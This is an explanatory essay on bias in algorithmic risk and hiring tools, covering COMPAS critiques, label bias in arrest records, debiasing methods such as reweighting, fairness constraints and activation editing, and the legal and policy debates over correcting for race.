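Researchers often warn that making a risk tool fairer makes it less accurate, so that courts release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai object that accuracy here is measured against arrest records. If those records are biased, some of the fairer tool's apparent mistakes may be corrections of that bias. This reasoning is sound, because even the perfect tool in the earlier example looked wrong when judged by re-arrests. But whether a particular tool benefits depends on the size and direction of the bias in arrests, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai offer only weak evidence on both.

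In one article, researchers estimate that race causes the average Black defendant's COMPAS score to be 12 to 19 percent higher than that of an otherwise similar person. COMPAS doesn't use race, so adjusting for everything it does use would have left no difference. The estimate must therefore reflect inputs the researchers left out. The researchers say they control for criminal history, but their list of variables includes no count of prior arrests, so the gap could come largely from Black defendants' longer arrest records. Those records may be biased, but the estimate doesn't show by how much.

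Cofone and Khern-am-nuai support their figure by citing another study that found a racial gap of about 11 percent in pretrial detention. The similar size of the two gaps doesn't show that biased arrests caused either of them.

They also argue that AI makes the bias worse. In their data, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high COMPAS score, and in the predictions of a model they trained on the data, this ratio rose to 2.66. But the model was trained to imitate COMPAS scores, not to predict arrests, and imitating scores with a cutoff can exaggerate a difference by itself. If 60 of 100 people with identical files have high scores, a model that predicts the likelier answer will call all 100 high-risk, and if only 40 do, it will call none high-risk. This exaggeration is a real danger in automated decisions, but it isn't evidence of bias in arrests.

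The paper's main test compares an ordinary model with one adjusted to flag Black people and others at equal rates, and checks both against re-arrests over two years. Its tables count a prediction of low risk as "positive", the reverse of the usual practice, which makes the results easy to misread. The next table restates them.

| | Ordinary model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Black people flagged as high-risk | 218 of 621 | 14 of 621 |
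| Others flagged as high-risk | 82 of 623 | 9 of 623 |
| Flagged but not re-arrested | 90 | 3 |
| Re-arrested but not flagged | 231 | 421 |

The adjusted model reaches near-equal rates by flagging almost nobody. It clears 277 more people than the ordinary model, and police re-arrested 190 of them. Police bias against Black people cannot explain 47 of those re-arrests, because the people arrested were not Black. A court might still prefer this model if it thinks detaining people based on a prediction is wrong, but that objection applies to risk assessment in general.

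A second version, which aimed to equalize error rates, supports the paper's argument better. It agreed with the re-arrest records for 76 percent of people, compared with 77 percent for the ordinary model, so the change barely reduced accuracy even when measured against those biased records. But it flagged half as many people and missed 261 of those later re-arrested, up from 151. Its error rates also remained unequal. Among people later re-arrested, it flagged 49 percent of those who were Black and 28 percent of the others.

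The argument also depends on what kind of bias the arrest records contain. If police catch a larger share of Black offenders than of white offenders, the Black people they re-arrest have still committed crimes, and releasing them still causes harm. The records make uncaught white offenders look safe, and correcting this error would mean raising some white people's scores. The records overstate the harm of releasing more Black defendants only if police arrest innocent people or make arrests for conduct that doesn't justify detention.

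The strongest part of Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's case is that COMPAS may predict the wrong outcome. It was designed to predict any new misdemeanor or felony, and a court may reasonably decide that a likely marijuana arrest is no reason to jail someone. They say the proper target is violent crime. But their clearest evidence of biased arrests concerns drugs, and police data on robbery and assault suggest the opposite. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also cite research that finds no racial difference in violent offending after adjusting for neighborhood and economic conditions. Even if that is right, overall rates could still differ, because Black and white Americans often live in different conditions.

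There is better evidence that algorithms can be made fairer with little or no loss of accuracy, and it does not depend on doubting the records. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used the New York judges to build algorithms that removed the racial disparity between defendants with the same potential for misconduct and also predicted more accurately.

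### How judges and police respond to the tools

A biased risk score harms a defendant only if it changes someone's decision. In the first randomized field trial of a risk tool, which covered 1,891 cases, judges made some decisions with the PSA's recommendations and some without. Judges who saw the recommendations followed them about 70 percent of the time, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that their rates of false positives and false negatives did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't. This held across race and gender, so the tool apparently did little to improve or worsen decisions.

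Judges can also add racial disparity. In Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24 percent longer than those of white defendants with the same risk score, a disparity that an audit of the tool alone would not have detected.

In Britain, some of the people who might use such tools or be affected by them have rejected the idea. In *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) brought together 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and 4 academics to assess 13 uses of AI in policing. One use was predicting re-arrest, with COMPAS and two British tools, OGRS and OASys, as examples. The British tools exclude race, and their developers check how well they work for different ethnic groups.

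All four groups that rated this use called it an unacceptable risk. Most groups accepted live facial recognition and the mapping of crime hotspots under certain conditions, so they did not oppose AI in general. They objected to predicting re-arrest at all, because "bias issues are still baked into this", and they doubted that a prediction would prevent any crime. The organizers had recruited mainly through a police program on racial disparities, so the result doesn't show what British police think in general, but it does show that officers who work on the problem, as well as outside critics, may reject re-arrest as a target.

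Participants suggested asking instead what would help a person avoid reoffending, such as housing or a job. OASys already includes questions about housing to help probation officers plan supervision. But to learn whether housing reduces crime, an evaluator would still need some record of who reoffended.

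## Methods of correction and what each assumes

A developer whose system fails an audit still doesn't know what the correct decisions would have been, so every method of correction relies on a substitute, such as a better record of the outcome, an assumption about how the existing record went wrong, a list of acceptable reasons for a decision, or data on people's race. If the substitute is wrong, the correction can leave a bias in place or add a new one.

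### Why deleting the race field fails

Deleting race from the data requires no knowledge, but it rarely works because other features carry the same information. Suppose a fifth of a lender's applicants are Black, so the odds that an applicant is Black are 1 to 4. A certain ZIP code, college and first employer are each twice as common among Black applicants as among white ones. If the three are independent within each race, the odds that an applicant with all three is Black are 8 to 4, a probability of 67 percent. A model with hundreds of features can predict race much more accurately. Ceccon and colleagues measure this by training a second model to predict the deleted attribute from the remaining features.

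A developer could delete those features too, but many of them also help predict the outcome. In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, the law professor Pauline Kim writes that race influences so much of American life that removing every feature correlated with it may leave no useful model.

Deletion works better when one item provides most of the demographic information. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that language models favored women when scoring Japanese résumés. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of this effect, but telling the models to disregard name and gender did not.

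A model that can't use race may also misjudge one group's risk. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a large US online lending platform, found that loans to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other groups. Adding race and gender to the risk model would correct the error but break fair-lending law. The change would presumably also raise prices for Black borrowers, so using race to make a model more accurate doesn't always help the disadvantaged group.

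### Predicting a different outcome

If the recorded outcome is a poor proxy for the construct, the most direct remedy is to train the model on a better proxy. This requires a second record whose errors are less related to race. Such a record was available for the hospital model, and training it to predict flare-ups of chronic conditions instead of costs nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-scored patients.

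Often a better outcome to predict exists in principle, but nobody records it. Coston describes a tool that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions used to look for benefit fraud. The tool predicted whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which could be an honest mistake. Fraud would be a better target, but establishing it requires knowing what the claimant intended. If investigators prove intent only in the cases they choose to pursue, a model trained on proven fraud would learn which cases they choose.

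### Reweighting biased records

A developer with no better record can make an assumption about the errors in the existing one. In the earlier example, a company's managers recognized only 50 of the 60 good workers among its 100 Black employees. Suppose the company also has 100 white employees, and the managers recognized all 60 of the good workers among them. A model trained on these ratings will learn to rate Black applicants lower.

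Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, leave the ratings unchanged but make some count for more than others. Each group has a number *λ* that sets the weights of its records:

*weight of a favorable record = e^λ / (1 + e^λ)*

*weight of an unfavorable record = 1 / (1 + e^λ)*

1. Set *λ* to 0 for every group, so that all records count equally, and train a model.
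2. Compare each group's rate of favorable predictions with the overall rate.
3. Raise *λ* for groups below the overall rate and lower it for groups above it.
4. Recalculate the weights, retrain, and repeat.

In the example, a *λ* of 0.405 for Black employees weights their favorable ratings at 0.6 and their unfavorable ratings at 0.4. The 50 favorable ratings count as 30 and the 50 unfavorable ones as 20, so the weighted share of good workers is 60 percent, the same as for white employees.

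Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the weighted records is equivalent to training on the true ones, assuming that the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness measure and that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as the amount of bias allows. If the measure is equal selection rates, the first assumption is again "we're all equal." If only 50 of the Black employees did good work, as the managers recorded, the same weights would distort an accurate record.

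To test the method against known answers, the researchers took a set of handwritten digits and changed the labels of a random 20 percent of the training images to "2". An ordinary model trained on these labels was 88.2 percent accurate, the reweighted model 96.2 percent, and a model trained on the correct labels 97.9 percent. But the researchers had given the method the true share of 2s, which was a tenth, and no employer knows the equivalent figure, the share of applicants who are really qualified.

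On the COMPAS data, reweighting for equal prediction rates reduced the departure from equality from 0.20 to 0.02, while the error rate rose from 31.5 to 35.4 percent. Error here means disagreement with re-arrest records, so some of the increase may come from correcting for bias in those records.

### Scoring applicants on explicit criteria

Experts who can't say which past decisions were wrong may still be able to say what the decisions should have depended on. Isley and colleagues tried this with the master's program applications described earlier. They worked with the admissions staff to draw up a rubric of 396 measures, covering areas such as coursework, work experience and the content of recommendation letters. They then had language models score each application on the rubric, and fitted a simple regression to predict the admissions officers' scores from the rubric scores.

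The researchers studied gender bias, which they added themselves by raising men's past scores and lowering women's by up to 2.5 points on average. They then compared the rubric with several methods that used the full text.

| What the model received | How well it revealed gender (AUC) |
|---|---|
| Full text | 0.996 |
| Text without names, pronouns and similar cues | 0.813 |
| Rubric scores only | 0.617 |

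When the bias was largest, the full-text model ranked almost no women in the top fifth. The rubric model hardly responded to gender cues, and at every level of bias it selected the class with the best gender balance and the highest original scores. Giving the rubric model the full text as well made it better at predicting the biased scores and worse at predicting the original ones.

In one rejected alternative, the researchers made a male and a female version of each application and averaged the full-text model's two scores. Both versions get the same average, so the resulting model passes any test that swaps the same cues. An auditor relying on such a test would miss that the model admitted substantially fewer women than the rubric model did, and a weaker class. The full-text model had apparently used gender as a proxy for qualifications it missed, and averaging removed the proxy without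 adding the qualifications.

A rubric does not help when the bias affects one of its own criteria. When the researchers rewarded applicants who had majored in economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men, the rubric model learned to reward those majors too, and the quality of the class fell as the bias grew. A rubric for lending could fail the same way if past loan officers had given too much weight to homeownership. The study covers a single program, and nobody has yet shown that the method works as well for race.

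### Equalizing a chosen measure

Developers who trust the recorded outcome can force the model to treat groups equally by some measure. They can add a penalty during training, so that the model minimizes its errors plus a multiple of the gap between groups. Pymetrics similarly constrained its hiring models during training. Developers can also keep the model unchanged and adjust the cutoffs. If a cutoff of 600 approves 80 percent of the white applicants who would repay but only 60 percent of the Black applicants who would, the lender lowers the cutoff for Black applicants until it approves 80 percent of those who would repay.

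Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed two versions of the second approach in 2016. "Equal opportunity" requires the system to select, in each group, the same share of people whose recorded outcome was good. "Equalized odds" also requires it to select the same share of people whose recorded outcome was bad. Meeting this second requirement may involve choosing at random between two cutoffs for some applicants. They tested both versions on about 300,000 US credit scores from 2003. A single cutoff for everyone earned 99.3 percent of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8 percent, equalized odds 80.2 percent, and equal approval rates 69.8 percent.

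The loss of accuracy can be much smaller. When Jiang and Nachum adjusted a COMPAS model's outputs after training, the departure from equal opportunity fell from 0.24 to 0.03, and the error rate rose only from 31.5 to 31.6 percent. Their own reweighting method did worse on both measures.

But if the outcome is biased, equalizing error rates can make the actual treatment of the groups less equal. Suppose the company's 200 employees are now applicants, and an accurate model selects the 60 in each group who would do good work. The developer checks the model against the managers' ratings, which wrongly leave out 10 of the good Black workers.

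| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate model selects** | 60 | 60 |
| Share selected among those rated poor | 20% (10/50) | 0% (0/40) |
| Share selected among those who really are poor | 0% (0/40) | 0% (0/40) |
| **Model with equalized odds selects** | 60 | 68 |
| Share selected among those rated poor | 20% (10/50) | 20% (8/40) |
| Share selected among those who really are poor | 0% (0/40) | 20% (8/40) |

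Measured against the ratings, the accurate model appears to hire too many Black applicants. The developer can equalize the rates by hiring eight white applicants who would do poor work, but this gives white applicants who would do poor work a one-in-five chance of being hired, while comparable Black applicants have none. The developer can't equalize the rates by turning away only the 10 overlooked Black workers if their files look the same as those of the 50 whom managers recognized. In that case, the only way to satisfy equalized odds without hiring anyone who would do poor work is to hire nobody.

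Equal opportunity does not cause this problem, because the accurate model selects everyone whom the managers rated as good. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves more generally that when the records mislabel some of one group's good candidates at random, equalized odds rules out the best model, but equal opportunity and reweighting can both recover it under certain conditions. This recovery depends on the errors being random. If managers overlooked the 10 because they worked night shifts, a model could learn to reject night-shift workers. It would agree with every rating and satisfy both of Hardt and colleagues' measures.

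### When race is uncertain or missing

Many developers have only estimates of people's race. If the errors are random, the developer can account for them by aiming for a smaller measured gap, as Alexandre Lamy and colleagues showed in 2019. In the lending example where 70 percent of applicants labeled Black and 95 percent of those labeled white were labeled correctly, the measured gap was 0.65 times the true one. To bring the true gap below 2 points, the lender would train the model until the measured gap was below 1.3 points.

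If the errors are not random, the true gap can be large even when the measured gap is zero. In that example, 100 of the 1,000 applicants were labeled Black, 30 of them wrongly, and 900 were labeled white, 45 of them wrongly. Suppose the lender approves 70 percent of each labeled group. It could have approved all 30 of the white applicants labeled Black and none of the 45 Black applicants labeled white. The true approval rates would be about 35 percent for Black applicants and 75 percent for white applicants.

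In 2020, Serena Wang and colleagues proposed training models for the worst case of error in the race labels. The developer states how wrong the labels could be, and training must keep the gap between groups small for every assignment of race within that limit. In their experiments, this left smaller gaps between the true groups than treating the noisy labels as correct. The guarantee fails if the limit is too low. If it is too high, the model loses accuracy to prevent disparities that don't exist.

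Other methods use no race data and protect whoever the model serves worst. Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues (2018) proposed minimizing

*average of [max(loss − η, 0)]²*

where the loss is the size of the model's error for one person. People with a loss below *η* count for nothing, and the smallest group the developer wants to protect determines *η*. If nine people each have a loss of 0.2 and one has a loss of 1.2, that one person accounts for 40 percent of the total in ordinary training. With *η* at 0.2, the same person accounts for all of it. In a test with a text autocomplete system, this method improved the satisfaction of minority users.

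A person with a large loss may only be an outlier, so Preethi Lahoti and colleagues (2020) trained a second model to find patterns in the first model's errors and give more weight to the people who fit them. The second model can find a badly served group if the features identify one, and it tends to ignore scattered errors. The method improved predictions for the worst-served group in data on incomes and law students, but not in the COMPAS data.

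Both methods assume that a large loss means the model is wrong. In the hiring example, the accurate model's largest losses are for the 10 good Black workers whom managers rated as poor. Training that concentrates on those cases would push the model toward repeating the managers' mistakes.

### Editing a language model's internal activations

A language model represents each piece of text as lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that some concepts, including race, correspond roughly to directions in these lists, so a developer with access to the activations can try to neutralize race in them. Karvonen and Marks did this for four open models.

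1. They gave the model invented case descriptions that signaled Black or white people and recorded the activations at every layer.
2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's, divided each entry by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction, *u*.
3. They found *b*, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along *u*.
4. While the model read a real résumé, they moved every activation *v* to that midpoint:

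*v′ = v − (v·u − b) u*

If texts about white people averaged 6 along this direction and texts about Black people averaged 2, a résumé at 5.5 would move to 4. The rest of the activation would stay the same.

Editing the activations reduced the racial gaps in the realistic prompts from as much as 11 percentage points to below 2.5 in every test, and usually below 1. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. Setting the position along *u* to zero instead of the midpoint left one family of models unable to give valid answers.

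Other versions have worked less well. Karvonen and Marks report that Nguyen and Tan removed about half of the racial bias in two smaller models, but that the correction carried over poorly to prompts with different wording. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) compared directions fitted to a kind of stereotype with random directions of the same size. For age, the fitted direction lowered the rate of stereotyped answers by 3 percentage points, while random ones had almost no effect. For religion, the effect of the fitted direction was statistically indistinguishable from that of a random one. Without this comparison, researchers could credit the edit with an effect it didn't have.

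*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) runs the test in reverse, adding a demographic direction to a model's activations and counting how many credit decisions change. If many do, the direction affects decisions even when the model's ordinary answers look fair.

*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) pushes activations away from the sensitive feature by an amount that the developer chooses by testing both bias and accuracy. Unlike a midpoint, a fixed push assumes that the direction of the bias is known. Gao and colleagues found that the bias reversed between OpenAI's 2023 and 2024 models, so a push that corrected the 2023 model would have made the 2024 model's bias worse.

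### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Two models of the same kind trained on the same data are often equally accurate overall but make different predictions for some individuals, because training involves random choices. Researchers call this model multiplicity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity therefore almost always exists, and that companies should have to look for it.

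1. Set a minimum accuracy.
2. Train many models, varying the random starting point, the sample of data or the features.
3. Discard those below the minimum.
4. Measure the gap in selection rates on data not used for training, and choose the model with the smallest gap.
5. Measure that gap again on fresh data, since the smallest of 100 noisy estimates is partly luck.

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) retrained a model up to 100 times on a standard income dataset. The disparity on new data fell as the number of candidate models grew, with no loss of performance.

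One objection to correction is that fairness must reduce accuracy. If groups differ in their recorded rates of repayment, a perfectly accurate lender will approve them at different rates. But this matters only for models that are already very good. A model's utility can be defined here as the share of repayers it approves minus the share of defaulters it approves. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 would repay in the first group and 600 in the second. A lender that made perfect decisions, except for turning away 200 repayers from the first group, would approve 600 people from each. It would still approve 1,200 of the 1,400 repayers and no defaulters, for a utility of 0.86. For any model with a lower utility, there is another that performs at least as well and approves both groups at the same rate. A lender that approves 85 percent of repayers and 25 percent of defaulters,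 for example, has a utility of only 0.60.

That proves an alternative exists, but the lender may be unable to build it, because the proof uses outcomes that nobody knows in advance. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general, although a lender with full information could efficiently find one that is nearly as good. They also show why a court can't rely on comparing results on existing data. A plaintiff could construct a rule that memorizes the answers, so that it is perfectly accurate on the lender's old data and shows no disparity among recent applicants, but is useless for anyone new. Courts would have to judge how an alternative is likely to perform in future.

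A company also needs to know when it has searched enough. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, give a stopping rule. If the smallest gap after *t* models is *u*, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the expected improvement from training one more is no greater than

*u × [1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))]*

The company stops when this limit falls below the improvement that would justify the cost of another model. With a gap of 8 percentage points and *δ* at 0.05, the limit is 0.9 points after 60 models and less than 0.1 after 1,000. The formula is cautious because it allows for the possibility that the next model has no gap. In the researchers' tests on credit, housing and employment data, the actual gain per model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models.

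The rule covers only retraining, so it can't rule out that using different features or predicting a different outcome would help more. A search also inherits label bias, because its accuracy requirement is measured against the labels. In the hiring example, a company that accepted no loss of agreement with its managers' ratings would discard the accurate model at step 3.

### What lenders do

In *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), 35 lawyers, engineers, regulators and vendors described how US lenders test and correct their models. Most who discussed the search for alternative models described a basic version that removes one feature at a time and retrains. A few described training thousands of candidates and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1 or 2 percent of the best.

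Many lenders accept almost no loss of performance. One interviewee said modelers would treat a change of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful. Another pointed out that lenders let a model's performance decline by 2.5 or 5 percent before retraining it, and asked why they would not accept the same decline to reduce a disparity. Executives can also reject an alternative and accept the legal risk.

Interviewees said they did this work mainly because of regular government examinations, and worried less about lawsuits. Black and colleagues collected their data before the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, so the lenders they studied were under more pressure than lenders are now.

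### Is correcting for race a form of discrimination?

The methods differ in when they use race, which matters in US law.

| Method | Race data in development | Race in each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a different outcome | Only to check the result | No |
| Scoring on a rubric | Only to check the result | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Optional |
| Separate cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Protecting the worst-served | No | No |
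| Editing activations | To find the direction | Only what the model infers |
| Searching among models | To compare gaps | No |

Separate cutoffs are the hardest to defend, since they treat two applicants with the same score differently because of race. In 1991, Congress explicitly banned using separate cutoffs or adjusting scores by race in employment tests.

Leaving race out of the decision can make a model less accurate and its results less equal. On the COMPAS data, Jiang and Nachum's method had an error rate of 35.4 percent when the model could use race and 42.6 percent when it could not, and the results without race were also somewhat less equal. Xiang warns in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* that the law could end up permitting biased systems and forbidding their correction. A 2019 federal proposal would have brought the law closer to this by protecting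 housing algorithms from disparate-impact claims if they used neither race nor close substitutes for it, but the final rule dropped that provision.

Kim argues that many uses of race in development are not discrimination, so they don't need the special justification that courts demand of affirmative action. Courts already let employers consider race in some ways, such as recruiting more widely to diversify the applicant pool. Kim also points out that building a model involves many choices, none of them inevitable. If several models are equally good, a white applicant whom one would approve and another would reject has no claim to be judged by the first. On this view, a developer who collects better data or redefines the target removes an unfair obstacle without taking away anything that anyone was entitled to.

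Opponents reply that purpose matters. The Justice Department's objection to race-neutral changes that aim to alter a racial balance could also apply to choosing among equally accurate models, because the developer chooses one by looking at racial gaps. Kim's argument is more persuasive when the developer can point to an error that the change corrects, as with the patient-care model, than when the developer chose a model only for its racial results. A correction that counts as racial preference has been harder to justify since 2023, when the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

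Xiang proposes to distinguish uses of race by their causal role, so that a developer could use race to cancel an effect of past discrimination but not to add a new one. The proposal fits the wording of laws that forbid decisions made "because of" race. It would also require courts to decide which differences race has caused, a question on which Kohler-Hausmann and the defenders of causal tests disagree.

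Many lenders avoid the issue by keeping race data from the people who build their models. Black and colleagues describe a compliance team that told modelers to change a model but did not let them see the results that showed what was wrong. One lender gave its modelers a tool that estimated disparities but limited how often they could run it, because it feared they would use it to work out applicants' race.

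### Withdrawing the system

All of these methods assume that the system should continue in some form. Coston calls training under a fairness constraint a common but controversial response to a disparity, citing a 2026 work by Arvind Narayanan, among others. When a model fails Coston's test of whether it predicts its intended outcomes better than race, the developer should instead reconsider the whole task, including whether it is suitable for prediction.

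Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, objects more broadly that fairness measures compare decisions at one moment and leave the consequences of those decisions unquestioned. If unequal policing has shaped the records and a high score sends people to jail, equalizing the errors changes who is jailed but doesn't address whether anyone should be jailed because of a prediction. Narayanan, with Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and Solon Barocas, has argued that systems that decide how to treat people by predicting their future share several flaws, including a mismatch between what they predict and what matters. The four would require developers to show that a system is legitimate before using it.

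Defenders of these systems reply that withdrawing one returns the decision to people, who have the same defects. A loan officer can't observe creditworthiness either, and never learns what happened to the applicants he turned away. In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a program that marked down women and people with non-European names. The program imitated earlier decisions by the school's staff and matched them more than 90 percent of the time. Withdrawing it did not remove the staff's prejudice, and the program had made that prejudice easier to prove because investigators could read its rules.

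Human decisions can also be worse than an algorithm's. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that an algorithm could have cut pretrial misconduct in New York City by up to 25 percent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 42 percent fewer people without increasing misconduct. But they measured misconduct from court and arrest records, and had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull found racial disparities in both judges' decisions and algorithms' recommendations, which suggests that neither is a safe default for avoiding racial bias.

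The reply is weaker when the system operates on a larger scale than any person could. A flawed screening model can reject the same person at every employer that uses it, whereas a prejudiced manager affects only one company's applicants. The reply also assumes that somebody has to make the prediction. In New York City, Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah found that clearer summons forms and text-message reminders reduced missed court dates for minor offenses by 13 to 21 percent. A court can send reminders to everyone without predicting who will miss the date. The assumption does hold for lending, because a lender can't approve everyone and its staff would have to make the same decision if it withdrew the model.
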